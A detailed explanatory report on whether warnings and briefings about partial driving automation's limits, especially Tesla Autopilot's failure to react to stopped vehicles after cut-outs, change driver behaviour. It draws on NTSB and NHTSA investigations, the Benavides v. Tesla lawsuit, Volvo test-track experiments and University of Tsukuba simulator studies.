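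The driver was not looking at the truck, and perhaps not at the road. He told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and told a police officer that the radio had distracted him. A witness in the next lane thought he was looking down at a phone or another device in his left hand. Phone records ruled out calls and texts in the minutes before the crash, but not other uses. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of the 29 minutes he used Autopilot on that trip, and not at all in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. At speeds below 25 mph, the software allowed 10 minutes without hands on the wheel before it gave a warning.

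The driver had owned the car for about six months. He had researched the technology before buying and had chosen a Tesla because of Autopilot, and a salesman had shown him how to use the system. He told investigators that the name was inaccurate because the car did not fully drive itself. He had received an owner's manual when he bought the car second-hand, but he had not read it.

The NTSB quotes the warning about cut-outs from the Model S manual without giving an edition. The copy that came with the driver's 2014 car may have been an older edition without the warning. In either case, he did not open the manual and so did not see the warning there, which means we can't learn from the crash what a driver who had read it would have done.

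The warning might have helped this driver. He noticed the large vehicle ahead leave the lane, but he did not see what was behind it. In Tesla's warning, that lane change is the sign of danger. A driver who had learned to look up whenever the vehicle ahead moves aside would have had at least 2 seconds to see a fire truck with flashing lights and brake. This assumes that he noticed the lane change when it happened, and the only evidence for that is his own account.

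He might also have read the warning and felt safe, because Tesla stresses speeds over 50 mph and he was travelling at 21. The word "especially" implies that failures can also happen at lower speeds, but a commuter in slow traffic could easily think the warning was about fast roads. He preferred to use Autopilot in the carpool lane, because other cars rarely change lanes there. That was a sensible way to avoid cut-outs, but he met one in that lane that morning.

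The Board found that the crash was probably caused by the driver's failure to respond, which it attributed to inattention and overreliance, and by Autopilot's design, which let him stop paying attention. It also cited his use of the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance and warnings, though he had not read the warnings. The Board faulted the design even though Tesla had issued those warnings.

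### Drivers who had reason to know better

Two other fatal crashes involved drivers with very different knowledge of the system. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry near Williston, Florida. The NTSB concluded from the driver's pattern of use that he relied too much on the automation and did not understand its limits. If so, better information might have helped him.

The March 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, is harder for advocates of disclosure to explain. A Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane and into a barrier, and the driver died. He had reportedly seen the car veer towards the same spot on earlier trips. This was a steering fault, so his experience did not tell him how the car would respond to a stopped vehicle. But if the reports are right, he knew where his own car went wrong, which is more specific than anything a manual could tell him, and he still did not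 correct it in time. Such knowledge helps only a driver who is watching the road when the car reaches that spot.

### Eight seconds in view

Individual crashes cannot show how common this pattern is. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after several Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier accidents. The agency's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, all on motorway-type roads. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds.

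At 70 mph, a driver must start braking hard about 2 seconds before reaching a stationary obstacle. A scene visible for 8 seconds therefore gives the driver about 6 seconds to notice it and react. NHTSA had data on what the driver did in 11 of the crashes. None of those drivers took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, when it could still have prevented most such crashes. All 11 cars had registered hands on the wheel. Nine of the drivers received no alert about their attention before the final minute, and four of those nine had received none at all since switching Autopilot on.

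Collision warnings did sound in most of the 16 crashes, but only immediately before impact. Emergency braking intervened in about half.

The agency later widened its analysis to 956 reported crashes. It set aside about half because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path, and 14 people died. Some of the obstacles were moving, including a lorry turning across the road and a child who had just left a school bus.

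NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the time for which an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of these frontal crashes:

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

More than half of the drivers had at least 5 seconds to react. In the 135 crashes where NHTSA could establish the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78 percent either did not steer or steered less than a second before impact. One second of hard braking slows a car by only about 18 mph.

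These numbers cover only drivers who crashed, not those who saw a stopped fire engine and braked in time, so they do not give the share of Tesla drivers who fail to respond. The agency also did not report which of the drivers had read the manual. Tesla's warning may have helped some owners avoid a crash, but nobody would have recorded it. The analysis does establish that the drivers who crashed seldom lacked time to react. Most of them needed to look at the road rather than react a few tenths of a second faster, so a disclosure would have had to change how they watched the road during the minutes before the hazard appeared.

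In its 2022 review, NHTSA examined 106 Tesla crashes of various kinds in detail. In about a quarter, the main factor appeared to be that drivers were using Autopilot in conditions where the manual warns of limitations, such as rain, snow, ice, or roads other than motorways. Some of these drivers may have known the limits and ignored them, while others may never have read about them.

### A recall to keep drivers attentive

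NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. This conclusion might seem to favour disclosure, since correcting drivers' expectations is one way to close the gap.

But NHTSA attributed the gap to Autopilot's design. The system did much of the driving and required little of the driver. It resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering and switched Autosteer off if they persisted, whereas the rival systems that NHTSA tested let drivers steer and then resumed by themselves. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control. Drivers might read one warning about stationary vehicles, but the design and the name encouraged them to rely on the system on every trip.

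Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot, just over 2 million, on 12 December 2023. It acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and said it would make the driver warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which functions were on. NHTSA's summaries of the remedy mention no new information for drivers about stationary vehicles.

In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and, on the same day, opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes and cites concerns from the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and they could easily switch it off again.

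By January 2026, 98.8 percent of the recalled cars had received the update, according to the figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The outcome of the second investigation is less clear. Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends* (2026), a USA TODAY article from April, lists five open federal investigations into Tesla but not this one, though the omission does not prove that the agency has closed it.

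One of the five is about a similar failure in Full Self-Driving, Tesla's partial automation for city streets as well as motorways. NHTSA (2026) found crashes in which poor visibility impaired the cameras and the software either did not detect the problem or alerted the driver too late. In these crashes, the software also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the case, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis, a stage that often precedes a recall (CNA, *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*). A manual can warn about poor visibility in general, but drivers may not realise that the cameras are impaired when the road still looks clear to them.

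### What owners know, and how they learn it

The Culver City driver did not read his manual, but one driver is little evidence about owners in general. The survey evidence here concerns what people believe about Autopilot. In Tesla's own survey, nearly 7 percent of respondents thought the name meant that the car could drive itself, according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in a lawsuit over a fatal crash.

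Seven percent of 2 million cars would be about 140,000 drivers with a dangerous belief. But the question was easy, and the Culver City driver would have answered it correctly. Someone can know that the car does not drive itself and still expect it to stop for a fire truck, and a survey about the name cannot show how many drivers make that mistake.

*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) reports another survey, by Teoh, that compared the names of five partially automated systems. Respondents were most likely to think that drivers could safely do things such as take their hands off the wheel when the system was called "Autopilot". So a manual has to correct a belief that the product's name encourages.

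Tesla's experts acknowledged in the lawsuit that drivers mostly learn to use Autopilot by trial and error. That works for failures that happen often and do little harm, such as braking for shadows or handling a certain junction badly. But drivers travelling at motorway speed rarely have a stationary vehicle come into view ahead, and the first time it happens may be fatal.

Drivers do learn to act early where failures are frequent. Nordhoff interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version of the city-street system, and asked when and why they switched the automation off. Many expected it to fail, so they took over before the car attempted a manoeuvre that they trusted themselves, but not the car, to perform safely. They mentioned heavy traffic, bad weather, junctions, difficult turns, construction sites, parked cars and emergency vehicles.

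Disclosure is supposed to make drivers take over when they see flashing lights far ahead. A driver who does this does not need quick reactions.

However, most of these users had learned from experience. The city-street system made mistakes often enough to remind them of its limits, and Tesla had also emailed drivers before their first use, telling them to pay extra attention and avoid complacency. Some retested the limits after each software update, since an update could change what the car did. Owners who had read about a limit once would lack this practice and might not know what had changed since.

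Nordhoff's interviewees were also unusual. She recruited them through Tesla forums and social media groups, and 91 percent were men and 30 percent were engineers. Enthusiasts who volunteer for a long interview about driver assistance probably know more about it than typical owners do, and may watch it more closely.

The interviews relied on what drivers remembered and chose to tell, and nobody timed a takeover. Drivers are more likely to recall failures they caught than ones they never noticed. Even in this group, some described the car switching the automation off because they had stopped monitoring it. The results make it plausible that knowing where a system fails leads to early takeovers, at least for keen users and common failures. They are much weaker evidence that an ordinary commuter who has never encountered a stopped car in the fast lane would also take over early.

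### Benavides v. Tesla: a clear warning that the driver never read

In the lawsuit mentioned above, a court had to consider how much a warning matters if the driver has not read it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He was pressing the accelerator, which raised his speed to 62 mph and overrode the cruise control's 45 mph limit for that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

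McGee later said he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At his speed, that is 11 seconds. The car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no warning of them and did not brake.

McGee's general picture of Autopilot was correct, but he was wrong about the one point that mattered that night. He testified that he understood the car was not self-driving, that he was responsible for controlling it, and that it would not stop at stop signs. According to the plaintiffs, however, he also believed that if there was a parked car, Autopilot "would stop and not hit it".

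General reminders had little effect on him either. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which suspend Autopilot after a driver repeatedly ignores warnings to pay attention. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot on. He had already received one on the trip that ended in the crash. About 66 seconds before impact, the car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator.

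Before the trial, Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to dismiss the claim that it had failed to warn drivers. Under Florida law, people who have not read a warning usually cannot blame their injuries on its wording. The judge wrote that the warnings in the manual appeared to be "accurate, clear, and unambiguous", and she found no real dispute that McGee had not read them. She still let the claim go to the jury because a warning can also be defective because of where it is placed and how it reaches people. Tesla had put the manual on the car's touchscreen. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, testified that drivers struggled to find the warnings there and that Tesla had no way to ensure they saw them.

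Cummings also argued that McGee would have driven less carelessly if he had known the car's true limits. The district court let her tell the jury this, ruling that she could reasonably infer it from his testimony without supporting scientific studies. The ruling concerned only what a jury may hear, and one man's account of his beliefs after a fatal crash is not enough evidence to show whether knowing the limits changes how people drive.

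Tesla (2025) answered the point about the touchscreen well by noting that McGee had not read the printed manuals of his other cars, so a paper copy would probably have made no difference. The company also argued that it had no duty to warn of so obvious a danger as speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone, and that McGee had ignored the alerts he did receive. These arguments are strong against a better manual but weaker against a compulsory tutorial, which would have reached McGee whether or not he read manuals. He had received no training on Autopilot, and Tesla had not required any.

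In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict does not establish that Tesla's warnings were inadequate, because the plaintiffs had also argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers better, and equipped the car with better collision warning and emergency braking. Tesla complained that no one could tell which theory the jury had accepted. A blog post from Marquette University Law School suggests that the jury agreed with the arguments about road restrictions and driver attention, which concern the system's design.

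Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On 9 July 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce filed briefs supporting Tesla. The coalition objects to the punitive damages and to any duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026).

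## Volvo's test-track experiments: informed drivers who still crashed

The drivers in the Culver City and Key Largo crashes had not read their manuals, so those crashes don't show what drivers do when they know about a limit of the car. Researchers at Volvo Cars came closer to testing this. They told drivers that they would have to intervene for hazards such as objects in the lane, then put an object in the lane after half an hour of automated driving. More than a quarter of the drivers hit it while looking at it.

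*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with a total of 106 drivers. Each driver supervised highly reliable automation for about 30 minutes, until the vehicle ahead left the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The paper's crash rate covers 76 of the drivers, 16 from the second experiment and 60 from the third. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later timed each of these 76 drivers' reactions from video in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021).

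### The briefing, the reminders and the drive

The researchers told all 76 drivers to supervise the car continuously, as in normal driving, and to intervene whenever necessary. They also told them that they could override the automation at any time by steering or braking, stressed the system's limits, and explained situations in which the driver would have to act. Pipkorn and colleagues give potholes and objects in the lane as examples, so the drivers had been told about the kind of object they were about to meet. Unlike Tesla's manual, though, these examples do not mention a cut-out. The 16 drivers in the second experiment got written instructions, and the 60 in the third got more detailed classroom training.

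The drive took place on a rural road at AstaZero, a test track near Gothenburg, Sweden. The car, a Volvo XC90, seemed to drive itself, but a member of the research team was driving it from the back seat. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz experiment. The car followed a second, robot-controlled XC90 at no more than 70 km/h (43 mph). There was no other traffic.

A test leader, also in the back seat, watched the driver's eyes on video and triggered a reminder after long or repeated glances away from the road. The first reminder, a text on the instrument display, read "Stay attentive! Look ahead" in the second experiment and "Driver inattention – Keep eyes on road" in the third. Drivers who ignored the first reminder got stronger ones, with additions such as a sound or a red icon. Half of the drivers in the third experiment also had to keep their hands on the wheel. If they let go for more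 than 5 seconds, they got the message "Driver inattention – Apply steering", and after 10 seconds a sound as well.

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, as intended. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) notes that drivers who got no reminders looked away for up to 40 seconds at a time. Those drivers must have been in the first experiment, since everyone in the other two got reminders.

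At the end of the half hour, the road curved and passed over a crest, and the drivers got two views of the object:

| Time before reaching the object | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 s (206 m) | The object comes into view for the first time |
| 8 s | The vehicle ahead hides it again |
| 3.5 s | The vehicle ahead starts to leave the lane |
| 2.5 s | The object is fully visible |

The car neither braked nor gave a warning. At 70 km/h, a car needs 24 metres to stop under hard braking at 8 m/s², so the last moment to brake was 1.2 seconds before impact. Drivers had 1.3 seconds to start braking after the object became fully visible, which is enough for most surprised drivers but not for all. Nearly everyone who avoided the object did so by steering, and all of them had started to steer at least a second before they reached it. The first view over the crest gave them extra warning. In the cut-out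 behind the delivery van, the driver had only 0.9 seconds and no earlier glimpse.

### Who crashed

Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object, or 28 percent. With a sample of this size, the true rate for similar drivers could plausibly lie anywhere between 19 and 39 percent. The rate hardly varied with the object or with the rule about hands:

| | Stationary car | Garbage bag | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
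| Hands could be off the wheel | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Hands had to be on the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All drivers | 8 of 30 (27%) | 13 of 46 (28%) | 21 of 76 (28%) |

For disclosure, the comparison between written instructions and classroom training is more interesting. Pipkorn and colleagues pool all 16 drivers who had written instructions with 15 who had classroom training in the group of 31, but their other figures limit what each crash rate could have been. Everyone who avoided the object steered, while ten of the 21 drivers who crashed never did. Only six of those ten were in the third experiment, so at least four of the drivers with written instructions crashed, and at most nine. The crash rate was therefore between 25 and 56 percent after written instructions and between 20 and 28 percent after classroom training.

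These ranges are consistent with classroom training having a large benefit or none. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the two experiments also differed in their reminders, and only the third experiment included the stationary car and the rule about hands. Still, at least 12 of 60 drivers crashed after classroom training that covered the system's limits, and few owners will ever get that much instruction.

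Only the object and the hands-on-wheel rule varied systematically within a single experiment. In the third experiment, the researchers assigned 15 of the 60 drivers to each of the four combinations of object and rule. Pipkorn and colleagues do not say whether the assignment was random.

Neither comparison tests the effect of the briefing, because all 76 drivers received it. The researchers would have needed another group that had the same drive, the same reminders and the same duty to supervise, but heard nothing about objects in the lane. In that group, 28 percent might have crashed too, or half might have, in which case the briefing prevented many crashes. The experiment would also need about 240 drivers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 40 to 28 percent.

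The experiments show that disclosure was not enough for these drivers, but people sometimes wrongly cite them as evidence that it was useless.

### Seeing the object and expecting the car to act

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last 2 seconds, so the usual explanation for crashes under partial automation, that the driver was not looking, does not apply here. Nearly all had also shown surprise on video, for example by changing their expression or posture or by fixing their gaze on something. Among the 60 drivers in the third experiment, half of those who met the car had reacted this way at least 8.5 seconds before reaching it, and half of those who met the smaller garbage bag had done so at least 6.5 seconds before, in both cases well before the cut-out.

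None of the drivers who crashed used the brakes. About a third never put a hand on the wheel. About half never steered, and the rest steered too late.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an "expectation mismatch," in which the driver sees the hazard but wrongly predicts that the car will deal with it, and so does not realize it is time to act. After the disclosure, drivers watched the road and noticed the object, but they did not brake in time because they still expected the car to help.

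The main evidence for this is what the drivers said afterwards. Gustavsson and colleagues (2018), as summarised by Pipkorn and colleagues, found that 20 of the 21 drivers who crashed (95 percent) had expected the automation to act, despite having been told otherwise. Of those who crashed, 77 percent said they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised too late. Most of the drivers who avoided the object had been unsure whether the car would act, or had not expected it to.

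Ratings of trust point the same way. After the event, the drivers rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how far they had trusted the automation to handle it:

| Trust in the car to handle the object | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 21 |
| Middle | 4 | 0 |
| Low | 26 | 0 |

Drivers with low trust typically started to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, and drivers with high trust 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that 0.8-second difference. The delay would matter more on a motorway, where a driver travelling at 75 mph who starts braking 0.8 seconds too late to stop in time would hit the obstacle at 46 mph.

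Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain continually predicts sensory input and prompts action when a prediction fails. A driver who expects no help treats the growth of the object's image as a reason to steer, but one who expects the car to brake or swerve also expects the growth to stop soon, and tolerates more of it before acting. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a simulator experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019) in which adaptive cruise control failed, without warning, to respond to a braking vehicle. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, who had no reason to think the car would slow down for them.

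Waiting is dangerous because the driver can learn of the mistake only when the car fails to act, and by then little time is left. The low-trust drivers typically steered 1.9 seconds before reaching the object. A driver who expects the car to steer at about that moment would have less than a second to notice that it hasn't and start steering, because nobody who started less than 1 second before reaching the object avoided it.

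The researchers collected all this evidence about beliefs after the event, which weakens it. A driver who has just hit a balloon car in front of a test leader has an obvious reason to say "I thought the car would stop", and one who has just swerved around it may well conclude that they never trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that the outcome may have influenced the answers, and treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. The video does not have this problem, and it is hard to explain why a person would watch an obstacle approach without touching the wheel unless they expected someone or something else to step in. But they may have expected that help to come from the two members of the research team in the car rather than from the automation.

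Trust also doesn't explain why 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. They steered only slightly later than the low-trust drivers. They seem to have shown surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, though this difference did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the drivers who avoided the object were still following the road closely enough to predict how the gap would change, while those who crashed were only watching in a general way.

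The drivers had heard in the briefing that objects in the lane were their responsibility, but 46 of 76 still reported high trust that the car would handle one. If these ratings are roughly right, the briefing failed to change that belief in most of the drivers. It is unknown how many would have reported high trust without the briefing.

### Differences during the half hour before

The drivers who crashed had often behaved differently long before the object appeared. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) analysed the complete drives of 54 participants and found three patterns that went with a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road ahead relatively little, fixing the gaze narrowly on the centre of the road, and being slow to look up after an attention reminder. The first was the most common, and 70 percent of the drivers who crashed showed it.

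Crashing was associated with looking at the road both too little and too much. A driver who stares straight ahead for minutes is not necessarily checking anything, but a system that uses a camera to measure only eye direction would classify that driver as fully attentive.

The drivers who crashed were looking at the object just before impact, apparently waiting for the car to respond, but many had already been supervising poorly for some time. They may have stopped checking the road because they trusted the car, or come to trust it because they had stopped checking and nothing happened. Either way, the briefing affected how they watched the road less than intended.

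Tivesten and colleagues combined the three patterns in an algorithm that was very accurate at classifying the drivers who crashed. They propose that cars with eye-tracking cameras could use it to detect disengaged drivers and reduce or switch off the automation. A patent application, *System and method for detecting and/or preventing automation expectation mismatch in vehicle* (2020), describes a similar idea, in which the car measures the driver's attention to the road against a threshold and signals a raised risk of mismatch. The sample had only 54 drivers, of whom at most 21 crashed, so the algorithm may fit those particular people too closely. It would have to work on new drivers before anyone could rely on it.

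### Hands on the wheel

The track results do not show that holding the wheel helps drivers react sooner to a stationary object, although many carmakers require it on the theory that physical involvement speeds up reactions. Of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel, 28 were doing so when the event began, and nine of the 30 crashed. Half of this group had started to steer by 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.6 seconds for the 30 drivers in the same experiment who could let go. The difference is small enough to be chance.

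The rule was strict for its time, as drivers got a reminder after 5 seconds with their hands off the wheel, while European regulations allowed 15. But drivers only had to rest their hands on the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues think drivers might stay more involved if they had to apply some force now and then, but they did not test this.

Holding the wheel may also help with other failures. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues (2017), who required drivers to take the wheel if they ignored reminders to look at the road. More of these drivers intervened successfully when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. A driver can feel the wheel turn the wrong way during a drift, but gets no such cue when the car fails to respond to a stationary object, because the wheel does not move.

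Stricter camera monitoring, which the NTSB wants from Ford, has a similar limit. The Volvo drivers who crashed were already looking at the road in the last seconds, so a camera that measures only gaze would not have detected a problem.

### A takeover request before the same event

Some of the same researchers later repeated the cut-out with conditional automation. In *It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022), drivers could do other things during a 30-minute automated drive on the test track, then got a request to take over before the vehicle ahead changed lanes. One group got the request 18 seconds before they would reach the object, and the other got it 9 seconds before. No driver crashed, although some had been absorbed in another activity when the request came.

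The comparison suggests that drivers could handle the event, and that those who crashed in the earlier experiments lacked a clear signal to take over. A general statement before the drive about objects in the lane did not give them that signal. A takeover request makes clear who is driving. Drivers who received one had to press and hold two buttons on the steering wheel to switch off the automation, so they were already driving manually when the object appeared.

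This also makes the contrast weaker evidence about disclosure than it first seems. The request changed several things at once, because it alerted the drivers, gave them at least 6 seconds to prepare before the cut-out, and ended the automated driving. The earlier experiments also used different drivers at a different time, so drivers were not randomly assigned to a briefing or a request.

The 2022 study also included a comparison group that drove for the same half hour with adaptive cruise control only, so the car controlled its speed and following distance while they steered. These drivers met the same cut-out without a takeover request, and none crashed either. They responded slightly earlier than the drivers who got the late request. Drivers who have been steering all along have no reason to wait for the car to steer around something. If this result holds up, leaving part of the task to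 drivers may do more to prevent an expectation mismatch than telling them about it.

An earlier track experiment supports the finding about takeover requests. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports that all drivers got through a simulated roadworks zone without a collision after a request. But they drove through the same roadworks three times, once manually, so they knew roughly what to expect.

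The research team knew where the object was, but a car cannot request a takeover for a stopped vehicle that its software has filtered out or that is still hidden behind another vehicle. Pipkorn suggests that other vehicles could report what lies ahead. Until they do, takeover requests will work for a known motorway exit or a mapped construction site, but not for a car that has just broken down.

### How far the results apply to real roads

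Six Volvo Cars employees wrote the 2018 study, which is a reason to treat its result with care. The result implies that the usual safeguards of instructions and reminders are inadequate, which is awkward for a company that sells driver assistance but convenient for one that hopes to sell cars that need no supervision. Victor and colleagues conclude that automation should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead and share control. Pipkorn and three co-authors analysed the video in 2021, and their analysis agrees with the original account. Pipkorn and one co-author were at Chalmers University of Technology, but the other two were from the Volvo team.

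A more serious concern is that the participants were all Volvo employees from the Gothenburg area, according to Pipkorn. They did not work on automated driving or as test drivers, but they may have trusted a Volvo more than other people would, especially one that colleagues were demonstrating. This could have raised the crash rate.

A closed track probably raised it too. The drivers knew they were in a study, there was no other traffic, and they may have assumed nobody would let them come to harm. If they suspected the person in the back seat could intervene, waiting would have been reasonable. But people in an experiment tend to expect something to happen, whereas a commuter does not. Drivers also reacted slowly under partial automation in a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, making their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later with Level 2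 automation than when driving manually.

A garbage bag looks like something a car can drive over, so a few drivers may have sensibly chosen to hit it rather than swerve suddenly. In the third experiment, five of the 30 drivers who met the bag never steered, compared with one of the 30 who met the stationary car. But the car, an inflatable dummy, produced almost the same crash rate as the bag, so this choice could explain the crashes only if drivers had also recognised the dummy as harmless. The researchers counted any contact as a crash, so the 21 drivers who crashed include some who had begun to steer and may only have clipped the object.

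The hardest objection to assess is that the automation was unrealistically good. A human was driving, and the car showed none of its limits in half an hour. Real partial automation drifts, brakes for shadows and disengages in bends. Pipkorn and colleagues expect drivers would steer more and trust the car less if it kept its lane less precisely, and the Autopilot users Nordhoff interviewed did learn to take over early where the car often failed. Fewer of the briefed drivers might therefore have crashed if the automation had been less reliable.

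But such everyday faults teach drivers little about stopped vehicles, which they rarely meet at speed. The drivers at AstaZero had to remember what they had learned through 30 minutes of flawless performance by the car. Owners are likely to go much longer than that without seeing their car fail to respond to a stopped vehicle.

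## The Tsukuba experiments: how the limit is worded

The Volvo experiments did not settle how much a briefing helps or whether its wording matters. Researchers at the University of Tsukuba came closer to answering both questions by giving groups of drivers different information and then putting them through the same events, mostly in a driving simulator. The work was part of SIP-adus, a Japanese government programme on automated driving. In *Human Factors and HMI*, Kitazaki, Itoh and colleagues (2018) conclude that well-defined knowledge of the system and experience of using it both helped drivers take over.

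In most of these experiments, though, the car issued a takeover request. The tests without a request are fewer and smaller, but they more closely resemble what happens when a car fails to detect a stopped vehicle.

### From no information to every situation

The first experiment, in 2016, concerned conditional automation. Itoh, in *Effects of system information on drivers' behavior in transition*, describes how 100 drivers split into five groups of 20. Each group heard everything the group before it had heard, plus one more item:

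| Group | What was new in the briefing |
|---|---|
| 1 | The system drives itself on expressways |
| 2 | In some situations, you need to take over |
| 3 | Take over when this message appears |
| 4 | An example: you need to take over when the car approaches its exit |
| 5 | All the situations in which you may have to take over |

Half of each group were 50 or younger and half were 60 or older. They made 11 drives of two to three minutes each, doing a visual search task on a screen while the car drove. In eight of the drives, the car issued a takeover request, and the drivers had 10 seconds before the automation switched off.

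*How Does Explanation-Based Knowledge Influence Driver Take-Over in Conditional Driving Automation?* (Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki, 2021) reports results for the same five levels of information and the same number of drivers, so this is almost certainly the same experiment. Telling drivers about typical situations raised the rate of successful takeovers from 55 to 95 percent, or from 11 to 19 drivers in a group of 20. Explaining what a takeover request is cut the average response time to the first request from 5.48 to 3.62 seconds.

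The first request came at a junction where the car had to leave the expressway, the same example group 4 had just heard. Some of the benefit may have come from hearing about that event beforehand. But Zhou and colleagues also found that drivers who heard a few typical situations did better than those who heard all of them, even in critical situations and ones the briefing had not covered. If that holds outside the laboratory, it is a reason to worry about manuals like Tesla's, where the warning about stationary vehicles is one of many.

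Experience narrowed the differences between the groups. Itoh found that success rates in some of the less informed groups rose as drivers received more requests, though less among older drivers. Zhou and colleagues found that the benefit of the briefing shrank with each request but did not disappear.

In one event, which resembled a cut-out, another vehicle hid a lane closure ahead, so drivers could not see why they needed to take over. They met this event in the second drive and again in the ninth. Itoh reports that drivers in all five groups coped well in the ninth drive, and infers that even people who have heard about every situation should practise, at least in a simulator.

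### Describing the function or the scene

A carmaker can explain the same limit by saying what the system cannot do or by describing what the driver will see when the system is about to fail. Zhou, Itoh and Kitazaki (2019), in *Effect of instructing system limitations on the intervening behavior of drivers*, compared these two approaches for partial automation. They recruited 96 people with an average age of 56 who had never used driving automation, and divided them into four groups of 24.

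Two groups heard the limits described by function, and two by scene. In each pair, one group also heard explicitly that the car might fail to alert them. The other got only an implicit warning, which Itoh describes as a reminder of their duty to monitor the car. Most carmakers rely on such a reminder.

Each driver made 12 drives, nine of which required a takeover. In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues list eight kinds of event and what the drivers had heard about each:

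| Event | Alert? | Functional description | Scene description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | Yes | "System does not work when traffic lines are not sensed" | Thick fog makes it harder to see |
| Undetectable lane markings | Yes | None | None |
| Heavy snow | Yes | None | None |
| Lane closed with pylons because of fallen objects | No | "System cannot recognize static objects on the road" | Fallen objects have closed a lane |
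| Lane closed with pylons because of roadworks | No | None | None |
| Lane blocked by a stopped car, without pylons | No | None | None |
| Expressway junction | Yes | "System cannot change lanes automatically" | The car is coming up to a junction |
| Lane ends | Yes | None | None |

So the drivers heard about only three of the eight. The other five tested whether the drivers could apply what they had heard to something new.

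The researchers had expected functional descriptions to be better for this. One hypothesis in Itoh's slides was that drivers who learned specific scenes would handle those scenes but not similar ones, while drivers who understood the function could work out the similar ones too, at least if they were young. This was reasonable, because "static objects" covers fallen cargo, pylons and stopped cars.

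Instead, drivers who had heard the limit described in terms of scenes intervened safely 95 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for those who had heard it described in terms of functions, so they failed less than half as often. They also reacted faster, in an average of 2.0 seconds compared with 2.3. The group that had heard about scenes and also knew that the alert might fail did particularly well, whether or not the car alerted them.

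Knowing that the alert might fail helped drivers less when they were also given functional descriptions. Zhou and colleagues concluded from the drivers' glances and interviews that this group tended to rely too much on the automation. These drivers may have taken a list of things the system cannot do to mean that it could do everything else.

### What 0.3 seconds is worth

A difference of 0.3 seconds sounds trivial, but at motorway speed it can decide whether there is a crash. Suppose two drivers are travelling at 33.4 m/s (75 mph) towards a stopped car 137 metres away, and both brake at 8 m/s². The driver who reacts in 2.0 seconds stops just short of it. The driver who reacts in 2.3 seconds covers another 10 metres before braking, and the formula for impact speed gives

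√(2 × 8 × 33.4 × 0.3) = 12.7 m/s

or about 28 mph.

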